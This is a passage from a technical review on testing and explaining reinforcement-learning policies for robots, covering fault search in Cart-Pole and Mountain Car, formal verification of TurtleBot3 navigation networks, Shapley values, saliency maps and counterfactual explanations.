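The search found an average of 2,367 faulty episodes in Cart-Pole, compared with 1,789 for random testing with the same number of runs. In Mountain Car, it found 466, compared with 390. These comparisons don't count the initial random runs. When Zolfagharian and colleagues counted those runs, the search's advantage fell from 32% to 25% in Cart-Pole and from 19% to 11% in Mountain Car.

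Faults were easy to find in both agents. About a third of the random Cart-Pole runs were faulty, so the study does not show how well the search would find a fault that occurs once in a thousand runs. The researchers also note that random testing could do better where simulation takes little compute, because it can run many more episodes.

The search is more useful for debugging when it also shows what the failures have in common. Zolfagharian and colleagues trained decision trees to separate faulty episodes from normal ones, based on which groups of states occurred in each. Each path through a tree gives a rule. In Cart-Pole, the rules had a median precision of 98.75% (the share of episodes flagged as faulty that were faulty) and a median recall of 98.90% (the share of faulty episodes that were flagged). In Mountain Car, the figures were 96.25% and 93%.

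One Cart-Pole rule flagged an episode if it included states from two particular groups but none from a third. To interpret the rule, the researchers looked up the typical cart position and pole angle in each group. In the first two groups, the cart was near the right-hand end of the track and the pole was leaning strongly to the right. The agent could keep the pole from falling only by pushing the cart further right, off the track. In the third group, the pole was leaning less and the agent still had room to correct it.

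The rule describes when the agent fails, but the cause may lie in the reward. The agent earned 1 for every step with the pole upright, and the researchers note that this reward did little to prevent the cart from leaving the track. A developer who reads the rule alongside the reward can test whether the reward is causing the failure.

The accuracy figures may overstate how well the trees would work on a finished robot. Half the episodes used to train and test them were faulty, far more than one would expect from such a robot. If only 1% of episodes were faulty, the same error rates would reduce the precision of the Cart-Pole rules to about 44%, so most alarms would be false. The faulty episodes also came from the search and the normal ones from random runs, so the trees may partly have learned to tell the two sources apart.

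For navigation, a bigger problem is that the rules don't include the order in which the robot visits groups of states, or how often. A robot that turns between two headings a hundred times passes through the same groups as one that turns once each way, so the rules could not be used to distinguish endless oscillation from a normal correction.

### Checking every input in a region

According to *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2026), safety-critical uses need formal verification because a search that finds no undesirable behaviour does not prove that there is none. The developer specifies a range for each input and describes an output that should never occur. A program called a solver then either finds a counterexample, which is a set of input values within those ranges that produces the bad output, or proves that none exists.

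Amir and colleagues used this method to choose between navigation policies for a TurtleBot3. They kept the networks small, partly to make verification easier. The nine inputs were seven laser distances, spaced 30° apart, and the angle and distance to the goal. Each network had two hidden layers of 16 units and three outputs, one for each action: drive 5 cm forward, turn 30° left on the spot, or turn 30° right on the spot.

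They trained networks with double Q-learning, PPO and Reinforce. Reinforce adjusts a policy's action probabilities directly, using the returns of complete episodes. For each algorithm, they used 52 random seeds and saved five networks per seed at different stages of training, which gave 260 networks per algorithm and 780 in total. All 780 had a success rate of at least 96% in training.

Three of the properties they checked concerned collisions. For a collision straight ahead, they gave the solver these conditions:

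- the middle laser reads between 0.135 and 0.185 metres, too close to drive forward safely
- every other laser reads at least 0.2 metres, so the robot has room to turn
- the goal is at least 0.2 metres away
- the output for driving forward is higher than the outputs for both turns

If an input meets all four conditions, the robot would drive into an obstacle it could have avoided. The other two collision checks moved the obstacle 30° to the left or right. To exclude near-ties, the researchers counted a violation only if the forward output exceeded the others by a set margin. For the Q-networks, this margin was 0.042, larger than the gap between the best and second-best Q-values in 75% of sampled decisions.

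They measured excessive caution by finding how close an obstacle straight ahead had to be for the network never to choose to drive forward. They checked different distances, narrowing the range each time, until they knew this distance to within a centimetre.

### Why a loop needs several network calls

The remaining three properties concerned loops in which the robot turns on the spot forever. In an alternating loop, it turns right, then left, then right again. No single decision reveals this fault, because it occurs when the second turn undoes the first. The check therefore has to include two copies of the network, one for each decision, and look for a case where the first outputs a right turn and the second outputs a left turn.

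The inputs to the two copies must also be consistent. Otherwise, the solver could put an obstacle in the first scan, leave it out of the second and report a loop that could never happen. Amir and colleagues solved this by making the angle between neighbouring lasers equal to the turning angle. If the seven readings from left to right are

l₁, l₂, l₃, l₄, l₅, l₆, l₇

then after a right turn they are

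l₂, l₃, l₄, l₅, l₆, l₇, l₈

Six readings shift by one place, and only l₈ is new. The distance to the goal stays the same, and the angle to it changes by 30°. When the robot turns back to the left, it returns to its original heading and receives the original scan. Because it has no memory or randomness, it then repeats the same choices. Two network calls are therefore enough to prove the loop is endless, as long as nothing around the robot moves.

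A robot that keeps turning in one direction takes 12 turns of 30° to return to its original heading. Checking for this requires 12 linked copies of the network, all choosing the same turn. Each copy has 32 hidden units, for a total of 384. Each unit can either pass on a value or output zero, and the solver may have to consider many combinations of these states. *Designing Control Barrier Function via Probabilistic Enumeration for Safe Reinforcement Learning Navigation* (2025) notes that deciding whether a violation exists is NP-complete, which means that no known method solves every case quickly. The collision checks usually took seconds and the alternating loops minutes, while the full circles took hours.

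### What verification found

Of the 780 networks, 778 violated at least one of the six properties. The two that passed were both trained with PPO. The table shows how many networks violated each property. For full circles, it also shows how many networks the solver reached an answer for within its 12-hour limit.

| Property violated | Double Q-learning | Reinforce | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collision straight ahead | 248 of 260 | 254 of 260 | 197 of 260 |
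| Collision on the left | 259 of 260 | 255 of 260 | 196 of 260 |
| Collision on the right | 258 of 260 | 252 of 260 | 207 of 260 |
| Alternating loop | 260 of 260 | 145 of 260 | 214 of 259 |
| Full circles to the left | 56 of 133 | 5 of 190 | 26 of 224 |
| Full circles to the right | 56 of 117 | 120 of 217 | 30 of 228 |

Verification also found that 120 of the 125 full-circle violations among the Reinforce networks were to the right. The other algorithms showed no such bias.

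The two networks that passed differed in how cautious they were. One would drive towards an obstacle just over 0.42 metres away, while the other never drove towards one closer than 0.88 metres. A robot using the second network could have trouble reaching a goal close to a wall, and none of the six safety and loop checks would reveal this.

The Q-networks did worst overall. Every one of them had at least one collision violation and an alternating loop. They were also the least stable. In 21 cases, a network passed a full-circle check but a later one from the same seed, trained for longer, failed. This happened 10 times with Reinforce and once with PPO. A developer who fixes a looping Q-network by training it for longer should therefore check it again. The study used only one reward and one small network design, so it does not show that Q-learning is always less safe. The solver also returned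 no result for 270 of the 520 full-circle checks on Q-networks, so their true number of violations could be considerably higher.

A violation shows that at least one bad input exists, but not how often the robot receives it, so 778 networks could fail verification after succeeding in at least 96% of training runs. Amir and colleagues argue that every combination of readings matters because a robot without a map can meet any arrangement of obstacles. That is a reasonable standard for collisions, but a developer who rejected every network with a violation would have had only two left to choose from. The PPO and Reinforce policies were random in training, and the researchers made them deterministic for the checks. A violation therefore shows that the fault could happen in the original random versions, but not how likely it is.

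Finding a loop does not explain it either, but the reward can help narrow down the cause. Amir and colleagues rewarded progress towards the goal, gave 1 for arrival and subtracted 0.001 per step. With their discount factor of 0.99, turning on the spot forever has a return of −0.1, so the robot gains nothing by looping, unlike the robot in front of the wall that earned a bonus for facing its goal. Wrong estimates or missing information are more likely causes, and the counterexample contains the exact observations for the developer to examine.

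Methods that need less computation than verification find fewer violations. A gradient-based search, borrowed from attacks on neural networks, found 1,421 collision violations, while verification found 2,126. Among the Q-networks, the search found only 405 of 765.

Verification checks only the properties that someone has written down, and some are hard to express as ranges of sensor readings. For example, it is hard to specify that the robot must not block a person, because laser readings do not distinguish people from furniture. The loop checks also rely on the robot staying in one place. If it drives forward, the readings no longer just shift by one position, because the new scan depends on the shape of the obstacles. A robot that circles its goal at a distance of two metres would pass all six checks.

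Policies with memory need a different approach, because their actions depend on earlier observations as well as the current one. *Probabilistic Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks for Single and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) estimates the share of possible histories after which a robot chooses an action that eventually leads to a collision. In a navigation task on an 8 × 8 grid, this took milliseconds, while the comparison method took more than 18 minutes. The estimate is probabilistic and lacks the certainty of a proof, but it indicates how widespread a fault is. The study also mapped the results cell by cell and found that the policy was sensitive to particular configurations near obstacles.

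## Asking which sensor readings drove an action: attention maps and Shapley values

Once a developer has found a situation in which the robot misbehaves, they can try to work out which parts of the observation led to the action. Feature attribution gives each input a score for its contribution to the network's output. If a robot turns away from an open doorway and the readings from the door frame have the highest scores, the robot may be leaving too much room around obstacles. If readings from a wall four metres away score highest instead, the developer has a different problem to investigate.

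### Saliency by perturbation and by gradient

Saliency is how much the output changes when an input changes. For a camera image, a saliency map can show the most influential regions as the brightest.

One way to compute saliency is to change part of the input and measure the difference in the output, which is called perturbation. Suppose the Q-value for driving forward is 1.0 when the front laser reading is 0.4 metres. If the developer changes that reading to 3 metres and the Q-value rises to 3.0, the reading has a saliency of 2.0. If changing a reading on the far left only raises the Q-value to 1.1, its saliency is 0.1. *Exploratory Not Explanatory* (Atrey, Clary and Jensen, 2019) lists several ways to perturb an image, such as blurring a small region, covering it with grey or painting over an object in the background colour.

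The other way is to compute the gradient, which is the rate at which the output changes as each input changes:

∂Q(s, a) / ∂xᵢ

Here xᵢ is one input, such as a laser reading. Backpropagation, the procedure that computes weight corrections in training, can also compute this rate for all inputs in one pass. Perturbation needs a new pass for every change.

The sign of a gradient can help with debugging. *Immersive Explainability* computed gradients of a robot's forward speed with respect to its policy's 15 laser inputs. A positive gradient meant the robot would drive faster if there were more open space in that laser's direction. A negative gradient meant it would speed up as an obstacle came closer, which a developer would want to investigate. Most gradients were positive or close to zero.

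The researchers simplified these scores to show them to members of the public, dropping the signs and rescaling each set to run from 0 to 1. A developer should use the raw scores instead, because the simplified ones hide which values were negative and give the most influential reading a score of 1 whether its effect is large or tiny.

Gradients can also miss the reason for an action. Suppose a network lowers the Q-value for driving forward by 2 whenever the front reading is below half a metre. At 0.3 metres, moving the obstacle by a centimetre doesn't change this Q-value, so the gradient is zero even though the obstacle is why the robot turns.

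*Explainable Reinforcement Learning for assisting Air Traffic Controllers* (2026) trained an agent to steer an aircraft to a target while avoiding a no-fly zone, and used gradients to measure the saliency of its inputs. The zone's coordinates had the highest saliency when the aircraft was near the zone, and the distance to the target became more important as the aircraft approached the target. These scores are a useful check that the agent responds to the zone, but an agent that responded by flying into it could produce the same scores.

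Perturbation has a different weakness when inputs are redundant. Suppose two laser beams hit the same box and either reading is enough to make the robot turn. Changing only one reading has no effect because the other still registers the box, so both readings get a saliency of zero. A method has to evaluate combinations of inputs to give these readings any credit.

### The Shapley value

Shapley values come from a method that the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953 for dividing the proceeds of a cooperative game among its players. When the method is applied to a neural network, the inputs are the players and the output is the proceeds.

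Let v(S) be the output when only the inputs in a set S are known. Input i's contribution to that set is the amount by which the output changes when i becomes known too. The Shapley value is a weighted average of this contribution over every set that does not already include i:

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

In this formula, n is the number of inputs, |S| is the number of inputs in the set S, and the sum runs over all sets S that do not contain i. With these weights, φᵢ is the average change in the output when input i becomes known, if the inputs become known one at a time in a random order.

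For example, suppose a robot has two laser beams, and the output is 0 with neither reading, 0.6 with only the left, 0.2 with only the right and 1.0 with both. There are two possible orders:

| Order | Credit to the left beam | Credit to the right beam |
|---|---|---|
| Left, then right | 0.6 − 0 = 0.6 | 1.0 − 0.6 = 0.4 |
| Right, then left | 1.0 − 0.2 = 0.8 | 0.2 − 0 = 0.2 |
| Average | 0.7 | 0.3 |

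The left beam gets a credit of 0.7 and the right beam 0.3, which add up to the full output of 1.0.

Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2025), in *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*, set out the four conditions that only Shapley values satisfy:

- The credits add up to the difference between the output with all inputs known and the output with none known.
- Two inputs that make the same difference to every set get the same credit.
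- An input that never makes a difference gets no credit.
- If an output is a weighted sum of other outputs, its credits are the same weighted sum of their credits.

Shapley values divide credit fairly, but they can still mislead a developer who looks at single readings. For example, when two beams hit the same box, the output may be 0 with neither reading and 1 with either or both. The reading added first gets full credit and the other gets none, so each averages 0.5 over the two possible orders, even though either reading alone is sufficient.

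If eight beams hit the box, each gets a score of only 0.125. If a single beam hits a chair leg and adds 0.3 to the output, that beam has the highest score in the scan, although the box as a whole has more than three times the chair leg's influence. The developer can correct for this by adding the scores of the beams that hit the same object, or by treating each object's beams as a single player from the start.

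### Which output to explain in a Q-network

A Q-network with five actions has five outputs, and the developer has to decide which to explain. Explaining the Q-value of the chosen action can highlight inputs that did not influence the choice.

In this made-up example, a robot is close to its goal and has a box on its right. It turns left because that action has a Q-value of 3.1, slightly higher than the 3.0 for turning right.

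| Contribution | Q-value for left | Q-value for right | Left minus right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average over recorded scans | 2.0 | 2.0 | 0 |
| Short distance to the goal | +1.4 | +1.4 | 0 |
| Box on the right | −0.3 | −0.4 | +0.1 |
| Total | 3.1 | 3.0 | 0.1 |

The distance to the goal has by far the largest effect on each Q-value, but it raises both equally, so it doesn't affect the turn. The robot turns left because of the box. To explain the choice, the developer should attribute the gap between the Q-values of the chosen action and a rival action. This is easy because, by the last of the four conditions, each reading's credit for the gap is the difference between its credits for the two actions. The rival can be the action with the next-highest Q-value or the one the developer expected.

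Shapley values explain only how the output differs from the average in the top row, so they can miss a constant bias. Suppose the average gap between left and right is 0.8 and the gap in a symmetrical corridor is 0.9. The readings share a credit of only 0.1, and most of the preference for turning left is in the average, which isn't credited to any reading. A developer who suspects a fixed turning preference can add a mirror image of every recorded scan, with the goal's angle also reversed, before computing the average. The average gap should then be zero for an unbiased policy, and any other value measures the bias.

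Beechey and colleagues distinguish three things to explain. A Q-value is a prediction of the return. Behaviour is the probability of taking an action. For example, if only the left reading is known, and the robot turned right in 70% of the situations with that reading, v for turning right is 0.7. The outcome is the return the robot would actually receive if it had to choose its next action without some of its readings and then continued normally. Beechey and colleagues argue that earlier studies often confused these and did not explain outcomes at all. The distinction helps with debugging because a reading can strongly affect an action without much affecting the outcome.

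### Filling in the missing readings

Calculating v(S) requires running the network without some of its readings, but a network with 24 inputs always needs 24 numbers. A program therefore substitutes other values for the missing readings, usually many times, and averages the results. When inputs are correlated, as neighbouring laser readings are, the credit each reading gets depends on how the program chooses those values.

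The marginal approach takes the missing readings from recorded observations without considering the known readings. KernelSHAP, a method in the popular SHAP software package for approximating Shapley values, works this way. If the left beam is known to hit a box at 0.3 metres, the beam next to it might get a reading of 3 metres from another scan. The resulting scan may be unlike anything the robot could encounter, and since the network did not train on such scans, its output could be almost arbitrary.

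The conditional approach uses only values consistent with the known readings. This keeps the scans realistic but can credit an input that the network ignores. Suppose two neighbouring beams always have the same reading and the network uses only the left one. Knowing the right reading determines the left one, so v is 1 with either reading or both, and each gets a credit of 0.5. The marginal approach gives the left beam a credit of 1 and the right beam 0.

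The marginal credits suit a developer looking for a fault in the network, because they correctly identify which input it uses. The conditional approach, which Beechey and colleagues use, instead credits each reading for what it reveals about the robot's situation.

A causal approach also accounts for how one input can affect another. Remman, Strümke and Lekkas (2021), in *Causal versus Marginal Shapley Values for Robotic Lever Manipulation*, compared this approach with KernelSHAP on a robot arm that moves a lever. The policy had eight inputs, including the angles of the arm's joints and the distances from its gripper to the lever. Moving a joint changes these distances, so they placed the joint angles before the distances in the causal order.

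KernelSHAP assigned more credit to the distances, while the causal method generally assigned more to the joint angles. Both sets of inputs contain information about the arm's position. Remman and colleagues found the causal result more intuitive because the policy controls the joints. But when the arm grasped the lever, the causal method assigned the least credit to the lever's angle, which should be important for grasping it. They suspected that the method had assigned some of the angle's credit to inputs earlier in the causal order.

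The network was the same in both cases, so a developer should not rely heavily on the ranking of inputs that carry similar information. A causal order would probably not help much with a laser scan either, because a box shortens several readings at once without any of them causing another. Intervening on one reading would leave its neighbours unchanged, so the method would reduce to the marginal approach.

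The recorded observations also affect the result. In *Exploring the Reliability of SHAP Values in Reinforcement Learning*, Engelhardt, Lange and colleagues (2024) tested KernelSHAP on six simulated control tasks, such as landing a spacecraft and making a robot walk. They found that as few as five observations gave a tolerable error, and that choosing representative observations by clustering worked better than picking them at random. The observations all came from ordinary runs of the policy being explained, so the study did not test what happens if a developer takes them from the wrong environment, such as corridors when the fault occurs in open rooms.

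### Faster Shapley values

The number of sets doubles with each extra input. With 24 laser readings there are 2²⁴, or about 16.8 million, and each may require many runs of the network. Programs such as KernelSHAP reduce the work by sampling only some of the sets, but they must repeat the calculation for every new decision.

Beechey and Şimşek (2025), in *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning*, instead train networks to estimate the credits. One network learns to estimate v(S) from incomplete observations, and another learns the Shapley values from those estimates. After training, a single pass gives the credits for any decision. They tested this on Q-networks that play a code-breaking game. In a version with eight inputs, which was small enough for exact calculation, the mean squared error against the exact values fell below 0.01.

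The largest version had 36 inputs and at least 280 billion states. Training still converged, after about 1.2 million updates for one network and 0.7 million for the other. The researchers had no exact values to compare the results with, but in one position they examined, the method correctly gave almost no credit to empty rows of the board. They also found a way to do without the first network, which halved the training time in a small test.

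A developer may have only the replay buffer from training, which contains decisions by older versions of the policy. Beechey and Şimşek showed that giving more weight to decisions the final policy would also make reduces the error, though not to the level achieved with new data. Laser distances are also continuous, so even a large buffer covers only a small part of the possible scans, which the researchers name as an unsolved problem. For a few suspicious decisions, sampling is probably simpler, and it avoids adding another network that could be wrong.

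### An attention branch on a robot's Q-network

In *Visual Explanation of Deep Q-Network for Robot Navigation by Fine-tuning Attention Branch*, Maruyama, Fukui and colleagues (2022) produced saliency maps for a Q-network that steers a real robot through a furnished room. A conventional planner divided the route into sub-goals. The network received a camera image, plus the angle and distance to the next sub-goal, and chose whether to drive forward, turn left or turn right.

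The Q-network was trained in a simulator using three kinds of image. In a segmented image, every pixel is labelled furniture, wall or floor. On the real robot, a separate network produced these labels from the camera image.

| Image | Successful runs in the simulator | Successful runs on the real robot | Collisions on the real robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | 46 of 50 | 1 of 10 | 8 |
| Depth | 47 of 50 | 5 of 10 | 5 |
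| Segmented | 45 of 50 | 8 of 10 | 2 |

The three versions did about equally well in the simulator, but the one using colour images failed almost completely in the real room. The researchers attribute this to differences between simulated and real images, which are largest for colour. Each version had only ten runs, so the advantage of segmented images over depth images could be due to chance.

To explain the version with segmented images, Maruyama and colleagues froze the Q-network's weights and attached a small network, called an attention branch, to its image-processing layers. They trained the branch to predict which action the Q-network would choose. The branch's last convolutional layer produces one map per action, and the attention map is the average of these maps.

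The maps looked plausible. On average, they highlighted the area in front of the robot when it drove forward and the side it was turning towards when it turned. The researchers also changed the direction of the sub-goal while keeping the image the same. In one example, the map highlighted furniture on the right when the sub-goal was 45° to the right, and furniture on the left when it was 45° to the left. VisualBackProp, an existing method that combines the outputs of the network's layers without further training, produced similar maps for all three actions.

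The maps were then tested numerically. The deletion test removes the most highlighted parts of the image step by step and measures how quickly the predictions get worse. The insertion test adds those parts back and measures how quickly the predictions improve. The attention branch outperformed VisualBackProp and a random choice of regions on both tests.

These tests measured how well the branch predicted the Q-network's action, so a good result shows that the highlighted regions affect the branch's predictions. It does not settle whether the map explains the Q-network, which does not use the map and has its own decision layers, separate from the branch.

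The branch could predict the Q-network's action correctly but base its prediction on different sensor readings. Suppose that in the training rooms, whenever a sofa is on the robot's left, open floor is on its right. The Q-network might turn right because of the open floor, while the branch predicts the turn from the sofa. The map would highlight the sofa, and removing the sofa would spoil the branch's prediction without changing the robot's turn. The branch also learns only which action had the highest Q-value, so it cannot distinguish a near-tie from a clear preference.

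The two networks share the layers that process the image, which is some reason to expect them to agree. A more direct test would be to remove the highlighted regions and run the frozen Q-network itself on the altered image. If the gap between its Q-values for left and right hardly changed, the map would not explain the turn.

The study also did not use the maps to diagnose the failures that occurred with colour images. Comparing maps for simulated and real colour images might have shown whether the network was responding to textures or lighting that exist only in the simulator.

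### Shapley values for a TurtleBot3

*Using Shapley Additive Explanations to Explain a Deep Reinforcement Learning Agent* (Remman and Lekkas, 2024) is the study closest to the laser-guided robots discussed so far. It applies SHAP to the SAC-trained policy of a simulated TurtleBot3, so the SHAP values explain the robot's commands rather than Q-values.

They coloured each laser point by its Shapley value and displayed the points around the robot. Individual points were hard to interpret, so they also clustered nearby points and showed each cluster's average value, which makes it easier to see which object a score belongs to. However, averaging does not correct for credit being split among many beams. The box with eight beams would still have an average of 0.125, while its sum would be 1.

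Many of the results made sense, such as an obstacle on one side contributing to a turn towards the other. But the policy also seemed to use information that the researchers could not interpret. They suspected that it had overfitted to its training map and was partly recognising where it was instead of responding to obstacles. Quiñones-Ramírez and colleagues had the same suspicion about their camera-guided robot.

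Strange scores do not prove overfitting. Remman and Lekkas also observed that small changes in the scan could change the Shapley values considerably, and unrealistic substitute readings could produce odd scores even for a sensible policy. They had seen similarly mixed results in their earlier work on the lever-moving arm, *Robotic Lever Manipulation using Hindsight Experience Replay and Shapley Additive Explanations* (2021), where they questioned whether treating correlated inputs as independent had made the values less accurate.

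A developer can test for overfitting by keeping the obstacles near the robot in place and moving a distant wall that has a high score. If the robot turns differently even though the wall is irrelevant to its route, it is probably using the wall as a landmark. Training on more varied maps would then be a reasonable fix. If the turn stays the same, the score is more likely to be an artefact of the method.

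The check for the camera-guided robot is slightly different. If the distance and angle to the goal received almost no credit for the gaps between Q-values, this would support the suspicion that the network was ignoring them, but it would not show why the network had learned to do so.

### Whether people understand the scores

In the user study for *Immersive Explainability*, 24 people watched a robot navigate in virtual reality. They saw 48 scenes, each with five obstacles, and after a few seconds of movement they ranked the obstacles by importance to the robot. In half of the scenes, obstacles had white outlines, with thicker outlines for higher saliency.

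The researchers compared these rankings with the ranking by saliency, on a scale where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. Agreement averaged 0.52 with the outlines and 0.42 without them. If ties are ignored, this means that people ordered about 76% of obstacle pairs correctly with the outlines and 71% without. The improvement was statistically significant, but the outlines had no significant effect on trust in the robot.

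The "right" order in this study was the one given by the saliency scores, so the result shows that people could read the outlines, but not that the scores correctly explained the robot's behaviour. Participants did fairly well without any outlines, probably by assuming that obstacles close to the robot or in its path were important. A developer would make similar assumptions, so a map that matches them can seem more convincing than it should.

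### From a saliency map to a cause

Atrey and colleagues raise this problem for saliency maps in general. They found 46 claims in 11 papers that used the maps to explain agents trained by reinforcement learning. For 40 of these claims, the researchers used a map to propose or support an explanation of the agent's behaviour. Only three claims came with further experimental evidence.

Atrey and colleagues then tested some explanations of their own on agents that play Atari games. In Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks, and can score well by opening a tunnel through the wall. The area around the tunnel had high saliency, which suggested that the agent had learned to aim at tunnels. If so, the tunnel should remain salient when it moves. But when they moved the tunnel by shifting the bricks sideways, the saliency changed considerably. It depended on where the tunnel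 was, so the agent had not learned a general rule about tunnels.

In Amidar, a game similar to Pac-Man, the on-screen score was often as salient as the player's character. The researchers changed the displayed score in four ways, for example by holding it constant or replacing it with random numbers. All four changes made the agent play worse, by different amounts, but the score's saliency followed almost the same pattern as before. The saliency map correctly showed that the score mattered, but not how the agent used it or how much changing it would worsen the agent's play.

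Human observers also mistakenly thought that enemies were more salient when they were close to the player. Measurements over 1,000 frames showed at most a weak relationship between distance and saliency, and moving the enemies closer or further away had almost no effect on their saliency.

Atrey and colleagues conclude that saliency maps are useful for suggesting hypotheses but cannot establish causes. Their experiments covered only two games and one training algorithm, and they don't show that the maps misidentified the pixels the network responded to. In Breakout, the map may have been right about the pixels while the explanation that the agent was aiming at tunnels was wrong. A developer could still make the wrong repair, because the repair depends on the explanation.

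Their remedy is to state the explanation in a form that an experiment can disprove, naming what is salient, what the agent has supposedly learned and what behaviour results. The researcher then tests it by changing the environment itself rather than blurring or masking pixels, which can create images that the game would never produce.

A hypothesis drawn from these scores is easy to test on a simulated robot. Suppose the robot turns left in a corridor, and the wall on its right has the highest score. One hypothesis is that the robot turned left because it has learned to keep its distance from walls. If so, it should turn right in a mirror image of the corridor. If it still turns left, the wall is not a sufficient explanation, and the developer should look for a fixed turning preference. With a laser-based Q-network, the developer can run this test without the simulator by reversing the order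 of the readings and the sign of the goal's angle.

Engelhardt and colleagues tested Shapley values on a larger scale by replacing one input at a time with its average value and measuring how much worse the policy performed. In five of six tasks, performance tended to fall more when the replaced input had a high Shapley value. The correlation between an input's Shapley importance and the return after replacement was strongest for a swimming robot, at −0.91, and weaker for more complex walking robots, at −0.53 to −0.69.

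The exception was a one-legged hopping robot, for which the correlation was only −0.04. Hiding any single input, however low its Shapley value, made the robot fall over, because a small error in its movements was enough to end the run. A navigation robot could have the same problem in a narrow gap, where a reading that changes its turn only slightly might determine whether it hits the wall.

The researchers also trained new hopping robots that each lacked one input from the start. Most reached a return of around 3,000 or more, compared with about 3,660 for the original, so the task largely did not require the individual inputs that the original policy depended on. A developer who finds that a policy relies on an unsuitable input, such as a distant landmark, may be able to remove that input and retrain.

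Hiding inputs one at a time has the same weakness as perturbation. Engelhardt and colleagues found that hiding several inputs together often made performance collapse, even when each had little effect alone. For a laser scan, it is better to hide or move whole objects. Even then, a high score does not show how far a box would have to move before the robot turned the other way. Remman and Lekkas's changed laser scans are meant to find that distance.

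## Asking what would have changed the action: counterfactual explanations

A counterfactual explanation is an input, close to the real one, for which the policy would have acted differently. It might be worded as "the robot would have turned right if there had been a box on its left".

### The definition and its two losses

Remman and Lekkas define counterfactuals for a robot that can choose any speed within a range. A developer rarely wants to know what would make such a robot turn at exactly 31% of its maximum rate, so the definition uses a range of outputs, B. If x is the real observation and f is the policy, a counterfactual x′ must satisfy

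f(x′) ∈ B and ‖x − x′‖ ≤ ε

where ε is a small limit on the distance between the two observations. In practice, a program searches for an x′ that makes two losses small. The hinge loss measures how far an output y lies outside the requested range, which runs from B₀ to B₁:

hinge loss = 0 if B₀ ≤ y ≤ B₁, otherwise min(|y − B₀|, |y − B₁|)

The proximity loss adds up the changes to the laser readings, where bᵢ is a real reading and dᵢ is the changed one:

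proximity loss = Σ |dᵢ − bᵢ|

The developer gives each loss a weight. A large weight on proximity favours small changes to the scene, even if the output then falls slightly outside the range.

For example, in the corridor where the TurtleBot3 veered left, the policy's commands were 0.964 for forward speed and 0.421 for turning, on scales from −1 to 1. Remman and Lekkas asked what would make the robot reverse almost straight, with a speed between −1 and 0 and a turn between −0.1 and 0.1. The hinge losses for the original scan are the amounts by which the commands exceed these ranges, 0.964 and 0.321, and a successful counterfactual reduces both to zero.

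For a Q-network, the hinge loss could be the highest Q-value minus the requested action's Q-value. If turning left has the highest Q-value, 3.1, and turning right has 3.0, the loss for requesting a right turn is 0.1.

### Why changing single readings produces noise

Remman and Lekkas first tried DiCE, a general-purpose program for finding counterfactuals, on the corridor scan. The scan had 180 readings, one every 2° around the robot, and DiCE could change each one separately. The result looked like random noise. Giving more weight to similarity with the original scan did not help.

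As with the substitute readings used for Shapley values, most combinations of separately changed readings match no possible room, so a developer learns little from the network's response to them and cannot build such a scene to test it. Remman and Lekkas acknowledge that the comparison may favour their method, which they designed for laser data.

The same problem can occur with only two inputs. In *Real-Time Counterfactual Explanations For Robotic Systems With Multiple Continuous Outputs*, Gjærum, Strümke and colleagues (2022) explained a policy that balances a pendulum. Its inputs included the x and y coordinates of the pendulum's free end, which always lies on a circle. Changing only one coordinate almost always moves the end off the circle, which would require the rod to change length.

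The researchers suggest either replacing x and y with the pendulum's angle, since every angle is physically possible, or adding the constraint x² + y² = L² to the search, where L is the length of the rod. Using the angle worked for the pendulum, but they expected independent inputs to be much harder to find for their other example, a ship docking in a harbour.

### Searching over virtual obstacles

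Remman and Lekkas's solution is similar to using the angle. Their program changes objects instead of readings, and describes each object with six numbers: one for its type (circle or rectangle), three for its position and orientation, and two for its size. Searching with one object therefore means choosing six numbers instead of 180.

The program then casts rays to calculate how far each laser beam would travel before hitting a virtual object. Neighbouring readings fit together because they come from the same shape. There are two ways to merge these readings with the real scan. Keeping the shorter reading in each direction gives the scan the robot would receive if the objects were in the room. Alternatively, the virtual reading can replace the real one wherever a beam hits a virtual object, even if a real obstacle is closer. This allows larger changes, such as moving a nearby wall further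 away.

A genetic algorithm chooses the objects. It starts with 100 random arrangements, runs the policy on each merged scan and scores the result with the two losses. It rejects any arrangement in which an object overlaps the robot. The search ends after 100 generations, or earlier if ten generations bring no improvement.

The calculations for two of the test cases took about 40 and 206 seconds. Gjærum and colleagues needed 0.04 to 0.21 seconds on average, because they searched a simpler model trained to imitate the network and then ran the network itself on the result. Speed matters if a robot has to generate explanations while moving, but a developer investigating a recorded fault can wait a few minutes.

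### Three tests on the TurtleBot3

In the first test, the real robot had no obstacles near it and its goal was straight ahead. Remman and Lekkas generated ten counterfactuals to find out what would make it reverse. The four they published all had an obstacle directly in front of the robot. When they placed a cardboard box in a similar position, the robot began by reversing. Counterfactuals with an obstacle behind the robot would have been worrying, because they would have suggested that the policy reverses towards obstacles.

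Next, they tried to make the robot crash. They put a large box in front of it, which made it reverse to the left, and searched for a change that would make it drive forward. Oddly, one counterfactual had more obstacles in front of the robot. When they added a small box slightly to the right of the large one, the robot moved forward at first, but then edged back and forth, turned right and drove round both boxes.

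The counterfactual correctly predicted the robot's first action, but not what the robot would do after moving and receiving a new scan. Remman and Lekkas regard this as a limitation of counterfactuals for any policy that makes a sequence of decisions.

Both tests set the weight of the proximity loss to zero, so the results show arrangements that were enough to change the action, but not the smallest change needed.

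The third test looked at the policy's preference for left turns. In a simulated scan with a box 2.5 metres ahead, the policy drove forward and turned left, both at 96% of the maximum. The researchers asked the program for a fast right turn instead, allowed it to add one object, and this time gave proximity some weight. All 100 counterfactuals placed the object on the left, and they still did when the proximity weight was zero. Remman and Lekkas conclude that the policy turns left by default in this scene, and turns right only if something blocks the left.

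### What the left-turn result leaves open

The 100 counterfactuals help locate the policy's decision boundary, which separates scans that lead to a left turn from scans that lead to a right turn. They don't measure the strength of the preference for turning left, because any policy that turns left round a central box and otherwise avoids obstacles would probably switch direction when something blocked its way.

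A developer could measure the robot's preference for turning left by gradually moving the box to the left, so that passing it on the right becomes the shorter route. If the robot switches to the right after 2 cm, the preference only matters when the two routes are about equally long. If it still turns left after 40 cm, it is taking unnecessary detours.

The counterfactuals also don't show whether the reward, the training data or the network produced the preference. The reward depended on the distance to the goal, the distance to the nearest obstacle, whether the robot reversed, and whether it arrived or crashed. None of these terms favours one side, but a developer has to read the reward formula to learn this.

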